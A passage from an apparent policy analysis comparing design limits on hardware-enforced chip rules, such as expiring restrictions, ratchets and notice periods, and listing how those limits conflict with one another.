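| Expiring restrictions | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces, because rules lapse | Reduces | Cautious states must win the same argument repeatedly |
| Baseline ruleset | Removes for small clusters | Leaves | Leaves | Removes for small clusters | Removes for small clusters | Nobody can force owners to fix its flaws |
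| Loosen-only ratchet | Reduces | Leaves | Removes for new rules | Removes for new rules | Leaves, if policies expire | Chips refuse corrections that tighten a rule |
| Tighten-only ratchet | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Worsens | Mistakes are permanent |
| Notice period | Leaves | Removes for new rules | Removes for new rules | Leaves | Reduces | Urgent corrections also have to wait |

Rollback protection, expiring policies and the tighten-only ratchet mainly protect states that rely on a restriction, so they do little for owners. Entrenchment has no row because it only keeps the other limits in place and removes none of the five powers itself.

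Several of these limits conflict directly:

- **Expiry and the loosen-only ratchet.** Approvers who can't tighten a policy can let it expire.
- **Rollback protection and the baseline.** The baseline has to be exempt from the counter, so its flaws remain available to anyone who wants to use them.
- **Notice periods and short lifetimes.** If policies lasted 30 days and new rules needed 60 days' notice, every policy would expire before its replacement became compulsory, and each change would depend on extensions.
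- **The two ratchets.** A chip that applied both to the same cap could never change it.
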